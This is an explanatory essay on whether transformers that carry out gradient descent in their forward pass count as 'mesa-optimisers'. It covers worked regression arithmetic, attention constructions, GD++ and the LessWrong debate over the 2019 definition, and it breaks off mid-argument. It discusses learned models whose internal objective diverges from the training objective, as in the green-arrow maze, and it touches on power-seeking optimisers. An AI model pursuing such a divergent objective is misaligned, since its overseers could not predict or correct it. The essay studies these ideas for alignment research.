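# When does a neural network count as an optimiser? Gradient steps, objectives, and the evidence from behaviour and mechanism

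## Background: learning from examples in the input, gradient descent, and what "optimiser" meant

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues reported that small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, can learn to solve regression problems by computing the same result as a step of gradient descent. They called the trained networks "mesa-optimizers", a term from AI safety for a trained model that is itself an optimiser. A critic replied that the networks contain one fixed update, which happens to match the gradient of one loss, and that the word "optimiser" is meaningless for anything that cannot adapt to a different objective.

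The arithmetic is not in dispute, and a small enough regression problem lets a reader do all of it by hand.

### Fitting a line by gradient descent

Linear regression is the task of finding a linear function that predicts one quantity, y, from another, x, using example pairs. Suppose the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and we want to predict y when x = 3. The candidate functions are y = wx, where w is a single adjustable number called a parameter or weight. Setting w = 2 fits both pairs and predicts y = 6. Most procedures for finding w by computer start with a way of scoring the candidates.

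An objective is a function that scores candidate solutions, and a loss is an objective to be made small. The usual loss for regression is the squared error, which for N pairs is

L(w) = (1/2N) × the sum over all pairs of (wx − y)²

For the two pairs above, w = 0 has a loss of 5, w = 1 a loss of 1.25 and w = 2 a loss of 0. Another possible loss, the absolute-error loss, adds up the sizes of the misses without squaring them, so one large miss counts for less. When no line fits the data exactly, different lines will generally minimise the two losses.

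The gradient is the slope of the loss as w changes. For the squared error it comes to

(1/N) × the sum over all pairs of (wx − y)x

At w = 0 this is half of (−2 × 1) + (−4 × 2), or −5. The negative sign means that the loss falls as w grows. Gradient descent moves w in the direction that lowers the loss, by subtracting the gradient times a small number called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step takes w from 0 to 0.5 and the loss from 5 to about 2.8. A second step takes w to 0.875 and the loss to about 1.6. A rate of 0.4 would take w from 0 to 2 in one step, while a rate of 0.9 would overshoot to 4.5 and leave the loss higher than at the start. When x has several components, w and the gradient become lists of numbers, but nothing else changes.

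The form of the update depends on the loss. With squared error, the gradient includes the full miss, (wx − y). With absolute error, it includes only the sign of the miss, so the gradient at w = 0, averaged over the two pairs, is −1.5 instead of −5. A program that contains only the squared-error formula therefore has no setting that makes it compute the absolute-error update.

The method of least squares can also fit a line, and it finds the w with the lowest squared error without the steps of gradient descent. Here it divides the sum of the products xy, which is 10, by the sum of the squares of x, which is 5, and gets w = 2.

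### The forward pass and self-attention

A neural network is a long chain of such arithmetic, with thousands to billions of weights. A forward pass is one run of a trained network from input to output, with its weights unchanged. Activations are the temporary numbers the network computes along the way.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a network for translating text. A transformer passes a sequence of tokens, each a list of numbers, through a stack of layers. In a language model, a token represents a word or part of one. For regression, von Oswald and colleagues put each x and its y in a single token, so the running example becomes (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 0), where the zero takes the place of the unknown answer.

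Self-attention moves information between tokens. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from each token by multiplying it by learned matrices. To update a token, the layer multiplies that token's query by the keys of the others, which gives a score for each. It then sums the values, weighted by these scores, and adds the result to the token. In a standard transformer, the softmax function first turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. Linear self-attention omits the softmax and uses the raw scores as weights.

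Suppose the matrices select x as the query and key and y as the value, and the layer sums over only the two example tokens. The final token's query is 3 and the keys are 1 and 2, so the scores are 3 and 6. With the softmax, the weights are about 0.05 and 0.95, and the output is about 3.9. This output is a weighted average of 2 and 4, so it can't reach the correct answer, 6. Without the softmax, the sum is 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30, and a further matrix can multiply this by 0.05 to give 1.5. One gradient step from w = 0 at a learning rate of 0.1 gave w = 0.5, which also predicts 1.5 for x = 3. The 2022 result developed from this match.

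### Learning while the weights stay fixed

In-context learning is when a model gets better at a task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. It became prominent with GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-3 tasks and a few worked examples purely as text, with no gradient updates. On some tasks it came close to systems that other researchers had trained for those tasks. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) give the example of a model that continues "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →" with "dog".

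This example is hard to interpret because language models see plenty of French in training. Garg and colleagues observed that it was unclear how far such models learn new tasks from the examples and how far the examples merely indicate a task already learned in training. Regression avoids this problem because a researcher can make up a new function for every sequence of examples. Garg and colleagues drew 20 random weights, computed y for a series of random inputs, and trained a transformer to predict each y from the pairs before it. They drew new weights for each sequence and trained on 64 sequences per step for 500,000 steps.

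Learning happens at two levels in such an experiment, which *When Context Sticks* (2026) calls by their common names, the "outer loop" and the "inner loop". In the outer loop, the training program adjusts the network's weights to lower its average prediction error over millions of different regression problems. In the inner loop, the weights are frozen, and within a forward pass the network must turn one set of pairs into a prediction suited to that set. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) describes the outer loop as a method for "learning a learning algorithm", since training produces a network that takes in a dataset and returns predictions.

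In the running example, the same frozen network must handle pairs from y = 2x, y = −7x and any other line, so its weights cannot store 2 as the answer. If the network represents 2 at all, it does so in its activations, and only during one forward pass.

The researchers wrote the training code, so it is clear that the outer loop performs gradient descent on a squared-error loss. The dispute is about whether the inner loop also performs gradient descent. The loss in the training code does not by itself show whether the network contains a loss of its own.

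### The 2019 definition of an optimiser

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the word "mesa-optimizer". It defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through a space of possible outputs, plans, policies or similar elements for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system".

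This definition has three parts, and people who disagree about the 2022 networks often disagree about one of them. The system must perform a search, the search must run over a space of candidates, and the objective used to judge the candidates must be represented inside the system. Ordinary gradient descent on the regression problem meets all three conditions. It searches the space of all possible values of w in a series of steps, and its objective is the squared-error formula in the program. Hubinger and colleagues counted machine learning's learning algorithms as optimisers on these grounds. They also counted planning algorithms, which search through possible plans and pick those that do well.

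A search in this sense can start from one candidate and improve it step by step, as gradient descent does, without listing the candidates and comparing them. Hubinger and colleagues called an optimiser that works this way a "local optimization process". But their definition of an optimiser sets no minimum number of steps and gives no test for whether an objective is explicitly represented or merely implied by the calculation. They acknowledged that "optimizer" had no general and precise definition, which would make it hard to tell whether a given model was one.

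A mesa-optimiser is a trained model that is itself an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues called the training process that produces it the base optimiser, and used "mesa", as the opposite of "meta", to mean one level below. The term refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it. This case interested them because the two levels could have different objectives. The programmers choose the base objective, which training uses to select the model, but nobody directly chooses the mesa-objective, which the model uses to select its outputs.

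Hubinger and colleagues insisted that whether a system is an optimiser depends on the algorithm it runs, not on what its behaviour achieves. They illustrated this with a bottle cap, an example from a 2018 piece by the AI researcher Daniel Filan. If a thing optimised a quantity whenever that quantity ended up much higher than it would have been without the thing, the cap would count as an optimiser, because it keeps in water that would otherwise spill or evaporate. But the cap is a rigid piece of material that does no searching, since it has no alternatives to compare and no score to compare them by. A person did the searching earlier, when looking for a shape that would hold water in. According to Hubinger and colleagues, an image classifier is usually in the same position. Training has optimised it for low error, but it does not in general optimise anything when it labels a picture.

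"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines a system's "behavioral objective" as the objective an observer would infer from its behaviour. Arguably everything has one, even a brick, though a bottle cap's may be only to behave like a bottle cap.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Filan asked Hubinger, in effect, why "optimiser" should be defined by a neural network's internals when these are so hard to read. Filan suggested that a behavioural definition might be easier to reason with, since gradient descent mostly selects for behaviour. Hubinger answered that one cannot tell from behaviour during training whether a model searches for good outputs or reaches the same outputs by rules of thumb, and that the two kinds of model may act very differently in a new situation. Two models that both search but have different objectives can also behave alike in training. If every maze in training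 has a green arrow at its exit, a model that heads for exits and a model that heads for green arrows look the same until someone moves the arrow. Hubinger argued that to estimate which kind of model training will produce, one has to know what each looks like inside, because training is also biased towards some internal structures, such as simple ones. Hubinger accepted that some cases are unclear, and called a thermostat "a little bit of an edge case" because it is so simple that even a behavioural objective may not be worth ascribing to it.

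### Behavioural and mechanistic evidence

Evidence about whether a network optimises can be behavioural, drawn from its inputs and outputs alone, or mechanistic, drawn from its weights and internal activity, including the effects of altering them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, similarly distinguishes evaluating behaviour from studying internal representations and computations.

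The regression experiment of Garg and colleagues is a case of the first sort. They tested their trained transformer on linear functions it had not seen in training and compared its errors with those of least squares, the best possible method for the problem. With 20 example pairs, as many as there were unknown weights, least squares made no error and the transformer had a scaled squared error of 0.02. With 40 pairs, the transformer's error fell to 0.0006. It could not have done this by recalling a function from training, because even the best match among the roughly 32 million random functions used there would have left an error of about 0.2. The network was evidently working out its answers from the examples, and Garg and colleagues could establish this without examining its internals.

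For an example of the second sort, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, froze a transformer they had trained on similar problems and looked for traces of the calculation in its activations. They used probes, which are small models trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's internal activity. They trained one probe to read the sum of the products of x and y (the 10 in the running example) and another to read the least-squares weights (the 2). The probes couldn't recover either quantity accurately from the input layer, but they could recover the sum from around layer 7 and the weights from around layer 12, the same order in which a person would calculate them.

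Sometimes no amount of behavioural evidence can settle a question about mechanism. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes two small networks, one with connections that loop back and one in which signals run only forwards, that respond identically to inputs at a chosen delay. Trials that set the input and read the output at that delay therefore cannot tell them apart. With a recording from a single internal unit, about 17 trials were enough to distinguish them at odds of 20 to 1.

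*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) stresses that the boundary between behavioural and mechanistic evidence is less clear than the labels suggest. Researchers often find out what an internal component does by altering it and watching how the output changes, so they infer the mechanism from the behaviour. Such an experiment still counts as mechanistic evidence because it requires access to the inside of the network.

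## The case that a network running gradient steps is an optimiser

Von Oswald and colleagues constructed weights that make a linear self-attention layer change a set of predictions exactly as a gradient step on the squared error would. They then showed that training produces these weights even when it rewards only accurate predictions. The case for calling the networks optimisers needs both results. Transformers can represent many algorithms that no training run has produced, so the constructed weights alone would show only that such a network is possible. And if we knew nothing about a trained network's weights, it could be making its accurate predictions in almost any way.

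### From a gradient step to an attention layer

No line of the form y = wx exactly fits the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3). At a starting weight of w = 0, the errors, wx − y, are −2 and −3, so the gradient of the squared-error loss is half of (−2 × 1) + (−3 × 2), or −4. With a learning rate of 0.25, one gradient step subtracts 0.25 × −4 from w, raising it from 0 to 1. The prediction at x = 3 rises from 0 to 3.

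In general, with η for the learning rate and N for the number of pairs, one gradient step changes the weight by

Δw = −(η/N) × the sum over all pairs of (wx − y)x

The prediction at a query point q is w times q, so the same step changes the prediction by

Δw × q = −(η/N) × the sum over all pairs of (wx − y) × (x × q)

The second formula has the same form as linear attention. For each example, it multiplies the miss by x × q, a number that compares the example's input with the query, and then it adds up the products. A linear attention layer also adds up products, each a score times a value. The two sums are the same if x is the key, q is the query and the miss is the value. The layer can therefore compute the change in the prediction directly from the examples, without computing Δw separately.

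Von Oswald and colleagues wrote down four matrices that do this for tokens of the form (x, y):

- The key matrix and the query matrix are identical. Each keeps x and replaces y with zero.
- The value matrix turns (x, y) into (0, w₀x − y), where w₀ is the starting weight. This is the miss.
- The projection matrix multiplies the sum by η/N.

The query token goes in as (q, −w₀q). The layer adds −Δw × q to the second entry, giving −(w₀ + Δw)q, and a final multiplication by −1 removes the minus sign to give the prediction. When x has several components, the product x × q becomes a dot product and the ones in the matrices become identity blocks.

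With the numbers above, the keys are 1 and 2 and the query is 3, so the scores are 3 and 6. The values are −2 and −3. Weighting the values by the scores and adding them gives (−2 × 3) + (−3 × 6) = −24, which the projection matrix multiplies by 0.25/2, or 0.125, to give −3. The query token changes from (3, 0) to (3, −3), and flipping the sign of the second entry gives 3, the same as the gradient step.

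The layer also changes the example tokens. By the same arithmetic, (1, 2) becomes (1, 1) and (2, 3) becomes (2, 1). The new second entries are the parts of y that w = 1 leaves unexplained. A second layer with the same matrices therefore receives a new regression problem with these as its targets, and can start again from w = 0. In *Gradient descent in activation space*, a critical reading of the paper posted on the forum LessWrong, Blaine (2023) describes this as updating the data instead of the weights. The two procedures are exactly equivalent for linear models, and updating the data suits a transformer because each layer adds something to every token.

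| Layers applied | Example tokens | Query token | Prediction | Equivalent w | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2), (2, 3) | (3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 3.25 |
| 1 | (1, 1), (2, 1) | (3, −3) | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (1, 0.625), (2, 0.25) | (3, −4.125) | 4.125 | 1.375 | 0.11 |

Further layers would move towards the least-squares solution, w = 1.6, and its prediction of 4.8. The loss at every stage can also be computed from the activations by squaring the second entries of the example tokens, adding the squares and dividing by 2N. After one layer, it is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5.

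### What training finds

For their first experiment, von Oswald and colleagues drew a random list of ten weights for each task, which they called the teacher. They drew ten inputs, each with ten components between −1 and 1, and used the teacher to compute y for each input. They trained a single linear self-attention layer on these tasks to predict y for one more input. For comparison, they took the layer whose weights they had worked out and fitted only its learning rate, choosing the one that gave the lowest average loss.

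On 10,000 validation tasks, the trained layer and the gradient step had the same loss and made nearly identical predictions. Their sensitivities, the amounts by which the prediction changes when each component of the query changes slightly, also matched. For any given set of examples, both models are linear in the query, so the ten sensitivities are the ten weights that the model has in effect fitted to those examples. The cosine similarity between the two models' lists of sensitivities, which equals 1 when both point in the same direction, rose to about 1 during training.

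Blaine considers the comparison of sensitivities the most important, because two models can have the same loss and make the same predictions while using different algorithms. But two linear models whose sensitivities have a cosine similarity of 1 are the same up to a scaling factor.

The other tests bear on the weights and on behaviour outside the training conditions. Von Oswald and colleagues averaged the trained weights with the worked-out ones, and the resulting layer did as well as either. Averaging two networks that reach similar outputs by different routes usually gives something worse than both, so this suggests that the weights themselves agree. (Doubling one matrix and halving another leaves the output alone, so anyone averaging the two has to bring them to a common scale first.)

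They also tested the layer on inputs from a wider range than it had seen in training. Its loss again matched that of the gradient step, including where both did badly. Doubling every input makes the step four times as large relative to the step needed, so a learning rate that suited the training range soon overshoots. A network that had learned to solve the regression exactly would not have this weakness, because least squares works for inputs of any size.

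Finally, they repeatedly fed the layer's output back into the same layer. They had trained the layer for a single pass, but its loss followed the curve of repeated gradient steps.

Blaine accepts the match but doubts that it is surprising. A linear model's gradient step is itself a linear transformation, so Blaine considers it almost a given that a linear transformer can represent it. This objection is too strong as stated, because the layer is linear in the query only for a given set of examples, and it has to build a different linear map for each set. But a weaker version seems right. A single linear attention layer can output only sums of products of three token entries, and for this task hardly any such sum is useful except the one that multiplies y by x by q, so training could have found few other solutions. The one-layer experiment is therefore very good evidence that the description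 "one step of gradient descent" fits, but rather poor evidence that training tends to produce gradient descent when the network could learn other algorithms.

### Deeper networks and GD++

Networks with more layers can compute their predictions in more ways, and plain gradient descent no longer matches their behaviour. Von Oswald and colleagues trained one network that applied a single layer twice and another with five separate layers. Both had a lower loss than gradient descent with the same number of steps, and their sensitivities did not match those of gradient descent.

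The researchers traced the difference to the first entries of the tokens. In the construction above, x stays as it was and only y changes. The trained networks changed x too. Von Oswald and colleagues gave the name GD++ to a version of gradient descent that does the same: alongside each gradient step it replaces every input x by

x − γXXᵀx

where γ is a small number and XXᵀ is a matrix that records how large the inputs are in each direction, taken over all the examples.

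Suppose there are two examples, with inputs (2, 0) and (0, 1). XXᵀ then has the value 4 in the first direction and 1 in the second, so the loss curves four times as sharply in the first. Gradient descent uses one learning rate for both. A rate that removes all the error in the first direction removes only a quarter of it in the second, and a much higher rate would overshoot in the first. With γ = 0.1, GD++ multiplies the first component of every input by 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and the second by 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The inputs become (1.2, 0) and (0, 0.9), and the curvatures become 1.44 and 0.81. On the next step, a rate that removes all the error in the first direction also removes about 56% of it in the second. The layer shrinks the query in the same proportions, so its predictions stay consistent with the examples.

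GD++ thus evens out the curvature of the problem as it runs, so each later step makes more progress. An attention layer can do this with little extra computation, since it already computes the dot products between all the inputs and only has to use x as a value in addition to the prediction error. The sensitivities of the deeper linear networks and those of GD++ had a cosine similarity of about 1.

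Blaine is torn about whether this counts as a confirmation. Blaine thinks researchers should look into a network's weights and propose an algorithm for them, but objects that GD++ gave the researchers extra numbers to adjust until the results fitted. That they had to invent a name for the method also suggests to Blaine that they went looking for one that would fit. This suspicion is reasonable about the choice of algorithm but harder to sustain about the numbers. A few settings that stay the same across all tasks cannot by themselves align ten sensitivities on thousands of tasks, each with its own examples and its own teacher.

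Blaine also asks why one-layer networks should match plain gradient descent if GD++ is better and training can find it. With only one step, the two methods are the same, because each layer takes its gradient step using the old inputs and then writes new inputs for the next layer. A one-layer network has no next layer, and its prediction comes from the second entry of the query token, so changing x doesn't affect the loss.

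### What the best possible layer computes

Such experiments leave open whether the regression task leads networks to gradient descent or the researchers happened to find networks that resemble it. In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) asked which weights give a linear transformer the lowest possible average error over random regression problems, then examined what a network with those weights would compute.

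For a single layer they have a complete answer when the inputs and the teachers follow normal distributions. The best layer performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent, starting from zero. To precondition a gradient is to multiply it by a matrix before taking the step, which in effect gives each direction its own learning rate. If the inputs have variance λ in some direction, and there are n examples, the best rate for that direction is

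1 / ( ((n + 1)/n) × λ + (1/n) × the sum of the variances in all directions )

With ten examples and two directions with variances 4 and 1, the rates come to about 0.20 and 0.63. Plain gradient descent would have to use the same rate for both. As the number of examples grows, the rates approach 0.25 and 1, the inverses of the variances, and the step goes almost directly to the right answer. The second term in the formula keeps the rates lower when examples are few, because a small sample gives little information about the true weights and a full step would fit chance patterns in the sample.

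If the variance is the same in every direction, all the rates are equal, and the best layer is the one that von Oswald and colleagues constructed, up to scaling. For ten examples in ten dimensions, each with variance 1, the formula gives a rate of about 0.48. This implies that the best layer still leaves about 52% of the squared error from always answering zero. With a hundred examples, the rate is 0.90 and the remaining error is about 10%. The layer can do no better than a single gradient step, which is a crude way to solve a regression problem.

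Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma reached the same conclusion for a different data distribution in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2024). This result does not guarantee that training reaches the optimum, since a run can get stuck on the way. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* proves that, for a single layer, training by gradient descent converges to the same solution that Ahn and colleagues found.

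The results for deeper networks are weaker, but they bear directly on GD++. Ahn and colleagues looked for weights at which the training loss is flat or arbitrarily close to flat, so that the gradient gives training little or no push away from them. They found a family of such weights for linear transformers of any depth. Each layer in the family takes a preconditioned gradient step and rescales the inputs at the same time. When the inputs have equal variance in all directions, this is GD++ except for the step sizes. This gives a reason to expect GD++ that doesn't depend on curve fitting.

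Ahn and colleagues then trained three-layer linear transformers on five-dimensional problems in which the variances ranged from 0.0625 to 1. In five runs with different random data, the weights moved towards the predicted form and the loss fell close to zero. The preconditioning matrices did not move towards those of plain gradient descent. But there is no proof that this predicted form is the best a deep network can do. Ahn and colleagues proved that the training loss can be flat at several places, and they don't know what algorithms all of these correspond to.

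The learning rates in these networks come from the training distribution. Ahn and colleagues contrast them with those of Adagrad, a widely used variant of gradient descent that sets its learning rates anew for each problem. The transformer's learning rates are part of its weights, so they stay the same whichever examples it receives.

### Where the match becomes approximate

All the exact results above are for linear attention, but transformers in practical use keep the softmax. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, summarised the paper on LessWrong in *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), and judged that the findings "pretty much hold" with the softmax in place. Blaine concluded from the same experiments that they don't, because the cosine similarity of the sensitivities comes close to 1 but doesn't reach it. Both describe the curves accurately. Blaine is right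 that softmax networks don't compute a gradient step and nothing else, but a gradient step is still roughly what they compute. Ahn and colleagues add that in these experiments the softmax generally made predictions worse, and that softmax networks typically needed more attention heads (copies of the attention operation that run in parallel) to do as well as linear ones.

One exact result also extends beyond linear attention. If the layer applies ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and leaves the others alone, the best weights have the same structure as before, at least for inputs with equal variance in all directions and with one restriction on the matrices. Such a layer ignores examples with negative scores, so it performs something like a gradient step on part of the data.

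Von Oswald and colleagues also tested curved functions. For these, they added a multilayer perceptron, a small conventional network that can turn x into a list of new features. An attention layer can then fit a linear model to those features. They compared the full network with a multilayer perceptron trained for the purpose and followed by one gradient step, and the two behaved similarly on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Blaine points out that the sensitivities again did not fully match.

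In the basic set-up, each token contains both x and its y, whereas text arrives one piece at a time. Chan describes a further experiment in which x and y came as separate tokens. A two-layer attention network reached a loss consistent with one gradient step. Its first layer learned to copy each token into the next position, which brings x and y together, and this copying appeared in training before the ability to learn from examples did.

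Language models are much further from this case. The networks in these experiments are trained only to do regression from examples, and Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that a language model picks up in-context learning without any such training. Blaine adds that a question about the capital of Germany does not look like something gradient descent could solve. Someone would first have to translate the question into numbers, and that translation would be the interesting part.

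Von Oswald and colleagues restricted their claim to regression problems in their abstract, and left room for other mechanisms behind in-context learning. Chan objected on LessWrong that they had explained the mechanism only for one-layer, attention-only networks. Von Oswald replied that it was fair to limit the claim to attention-only transformers and simple problems, and that he was looking for a way to test the hypothesis in pretrained models.

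### From "gradient descent" to "optimiser"

In the first version of the abstract, from December 2022, trained transformers "implement gradient descent in their forward pass", and the word "mesa-optimizer" does not appear. In a later version, they "become mesa-optimizers". Some readers had already described the result that way. In the comments under Chan's post, David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes as davidad, complained that a reader could skim the whole summary and miss the headline, "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice".

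Another commenter disagreed, writing that the networks were technically running an internal optimisation process. But much of what makes optimisers worrying, such as a tendency to seek power, depends on what they optimise. A system may have reasons to gain influence over the world if its objective scores outputs by their consequences in the world, but it has no such reasons if its objective is the squared error on ten pairs of numbers.

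Chan replied that Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimiser by search and an objective, not by power. The networks use gradient descent, which is clearly an optimisation algorithm, to lower a particular loss. Chan also pointed out that the training loop, which adjusts a network's weights by very similar means, doesn't seek power either. A definition that required power-seeking would exclude the program that trains neural networks, which Chan thought was a bad result. He did not consider the networks direct evidence that transformers contain power-seeking agents, except perhaps for a reader who had doubted the possibility only because neural networks seemed unable to implement any optimiser.

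The reply succeeds in showing that the word "optimiser" applies, and the commenter more or less conceded this. The commenter answered that these networks may well be optimisers, but that most functions, such as (x² − 2)², are perfectly safe to optimise, and that the worry had always been about the unsafe ones. After that, the two disagreed about how much the result mattered.

A further comment in the thread argued that the result could matter even if the networks themselves pose no danger, because it bears on what training tends to produce. Some people had thought that a learned optimiser was unlikely to appear inside a network, because it would be inefficient or because training does not tend to favour it. The regression networks are evidence against this view. They do not address the separate argument that training will favour optimisers that merely fit a model to data over optimisers with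 aims in the world. Even the evidence against the first view needs some care, since a training task that consists entirely of fitting lines to examples is about as favourable to a learned line-fitter as a task could be.

The 2019 definition requires a system to explicitly represent its objective as well as search. In the worked example, the network goes from w = 0 to 1 to 1.375, and each value fits the examples better than the last, as in a local search. Explicit representation is harder to grant, because the network contains the misses but no part of it squares them and adds them up to compute the loss.

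A defender can extend Chan's comparison with ordinary training. Someone who writes a regression program by hand usually includes a line that computes the loss so they can watch it fall. The update uses only the gradient formula, so the program would pass through the same values of w without that line. If the shortened program is still an optimiser, it is hard to see why a network that carries out the same update in its activations should not be one.

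## The case that a fixed gradient step is not an optimiser

In the comments under Chan's summary, a critic who writes as nostalgebraist accepted that the networks of von Oswald and colleagues compute gradient steps, but argued that they are not optimisers because they compute the gradient of one particular loss and contain nothing that could compute the gradient of any other. The same reason applies equally to a regression program with no line of code for the loss.

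The argument has five steps:

1. On the 2019 definition, an optimiser contains an explicit representation of its objective.
2. A program that takes in a function and differentiates it is fundamentally different from a program that computes one fixed function g, where g happens to be the derivative of some function F.
3. The trained layers compute a fixed g.
4. They therefore represent no objective, and nobody could redirect them to a different loss.
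5. Someone might call them optimisers anyway, without asking that an optimiser be able to adapt to a new objective. But then every program optimises something, namely a function that is highest when the program does whatever it does, and the word is vacuous.

Steps 1 to 4 are about what the networks contain. Step 5 is a general claim about the word "optimiser", and it could be false even if the first four steps are true.

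### Two kinds of program

For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3), the squared-error loss is 1.25w² − 4w + 3.25. We can estimate its slope at w = 0 by computing the loss there and at w = 0.001, then dividing the change by 0.001. The loss falls from 3.25 to about 3.246, so the slope is about −4. A program that works this way takes the loss as an input and can use any loss. If it is given the average absolute error instead, the loss falls from 2.5 to 2.4985 and the program returns −1.5. With an added line that moves w against the slope, the program performs gradient descent on whichever loss it is given.

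Another program contains only the formula 2.5w − 4. It also returns −4 at w = 0, and it matches the squared-error slope at every other w. But it has no input for a loss, so someone would have to write a different formula to get −1.5 at w = 0. With the same extra line, this program performs a fixed gradient step.

The attention layer is a little more flexible than the formula 2.5w − 4, because it computes the two numbers, here 2.5 and 4, from the examples it receives. But it still cannot take a loss function as an input, because its matrices implement only the squared-error calculation.

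Nostalgebraist used brackets to show the difference, writing that the networks "implement [gradient descent on L2 loss]" and do not "implement [gradient descent] on [L2 loss]". L2 loss is another name for squared error. The first phrase describes a single procedure with the loss built in, while the second describes a general procedure that takes the loss as an input. The sentence "this circuit multiplies by two" is ambiguous in the same way. A pocket calculator multiplies by two when someone enters a 2, and could multiply by three just as readily. A circuit that shifts every binary digit one place to the left also multiplies by two, but it cannot multiply by three.

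On this reading, the claim that the networks implement gradient descent is true and informative, provided that it includes the words in the first set of brackets. Nostalgebraist objected only to concluding from this claim that the networks are optimisers.

The critic's standard also has the awkward consequence that a regression program with a hand-typed gradient formula is not an optimiser, while one that receives the loss as an input is, even if both pass through the same values of w. A defender of the networks can fairly say that this standard is stricter than the 2019 definition, unless a gradient formula alone does not count as an explicit representation of the objective.

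### Changing one label

The difference between the brackets shows up when one example is an outlier. Suppose we use the same two pairs, a starting weight of 0 and a learning rate of 0.25, but change the label 3 to 30. The squared-error gradient at w = 0 is half of (−2 × 1) + (−30 × 2), or −31. The step takes w to 7.75, and the prediction at x = 3 is then 23.25 instead of 3.

A step on the absolute error, or L1 loss, uses only the sign of each miss. Both misses are negative before and after the change, so the gradient is half of (−1 × 1) + (−1 × 2), or −1.5, in both cases. The step takes w to 0.375 and the prediction to 1.125 with or without the outlier.

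| Second label | w after L2 step | L2 prediction at x = 3 | w after L1 step | L1 prediction at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.375 | 1.125 |
| 30 | 7.75 | 23.25 | 0.375 | 1.125 |
| −30 | −7.25 | −21.75 | −0.125 | −0.375 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 1.125 | 0.375 | 1.125 |

The attention layer follows the L2 columns whatever labels it receives. With y₁ and y₂ for the two labels, its prediction at x = 3 is

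0.375 × (y₁ + 2y₂)

This is linear in the labels, so doubling both of them doubles the prediction. The L1 step replaces each label with its sign, so doubling the labels doesn't change its prediction. No linear formula can match that for all labels. GD++ and the preconditioned steps of Ahn and colleagues can't match it either, because they change how the inputs x enter the calculation but keep the prediction linear in the labels.

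The last row of the table shows that the two steps can coincide. For positive labels, they coincide whenever y₁ + 2y₂ = 3. They also coincide if every miss is 1 or −1, since each miss then equals its sign. But the layer has not switched to the L1 loss in these cases, and changing the second label from 0.5 to 0.6 makes the predictions differ again.

A user could make the layer perform an L1 step by replacing every label with its sign before entering the examples. The layer would receive (1, 1) and (2, 1) and predict 1.125. But the user would have computed the part of the L1 gradient that the layer lacks, and this method works for only one step. After two L1 steps the prediction should be 2.25, but two layers give about 1.55 because the second step needs the signs of the new prediction errors, which nothing in the network computes.

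Nostalgebraist thought that someone could probably construct similar layers for the L1 step. They would need a component that computes the sign of a number, which a multilayer perceptron can do approximately but linear attention cannot. But those layers would contain a different fixed g and would be just as unable to take an L2 step. Chan accepted that it makes sense to think of an optimiser as a retargetable search, and asked how much of a network you can change before it counts as a new one.

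The examples do change the objective in one respect. With the label 3, the squared error as a function of w is 1.25w² − 4w + 3.25, which is lowest at w = 1.6. With the label 30, it is 1.25w² − 31w + 226, which is lowest at w = 12.4. The same frozen layer takes a correct step on either function. The rule that turns a set of examples into a score stays fixed. So "couldn't be redirected" is too strong if it means that the layer always moves towards the same value of w, but right if it means that the layer always uses squared error.

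### A score that every program maximises

Step 5 depends on a claim that sounds like an exaggeration but has a two-line proof. Take any program P that returns an output P(x) for each input x. Define a score for pairs of inputs and outputs:

U(x, y) = 1 if y = P(x), and 0 otherwise

For every input, U assigns 1 to P's output and 0 to every alternative, so P maximises U. If P uses random numbers, the same argument holds when we count them as part of the input.

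The proof applies to a program that rounds numbers to the nearest integer, a program that always prints the letter A, and a program full of bugs, since U gives buggy outputs a score of 1 too. If we count what an object does as its output, the proof also applies to the bottle cap in the 2019 paper. Everything therefore maximises some function, so saying this of a particular program gives us no information about it. Knowing U doesn't help us predict what P will do either, because we would have to run P to work out which output scores 1 on a new input.

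Arbital's *Expected utility agent*, a reference article on decision theory, warns that it is easy to slide from saying a system "can be viewed as" a maximiser to saying it "is" one, when a system that fits the description may have no internal structure resembling it. U is an example of how little a system needs to fit the description.

A definition could drop adaptability and still improve on U, as long as it restricted the choice of function in some other way. The defenders of the regression networks name a specific function, the squared error on the examples, which statisticians were using long before anyone trained a transformer. They also name a procedure that lowers it in steps. A definition with restrictions like these could still exclude almost everything, since neither a rounding program nor a bottle cap lowers the squared error of a line through its inputs. Nostalgebraist is right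 that an unrestricted choice of function makes the word empty, but that does not show that adaptability is the only restriction that can give it content.

### The same construction in arguments about agents

The score U predates the dispute about transformers. In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used it against a common inference about advanced AI. The inference started from coherence arguments, whose conclusion is that an agent that breaks certain consistency rules in its choices will do worse by its own preferences than it could have. An agent that obeys the rules acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, which scores outcomes. People inferred that a very capable AI would be a utility maximiser and would therefore pursue goals in the dangerous ways they expected of utility maximisers.

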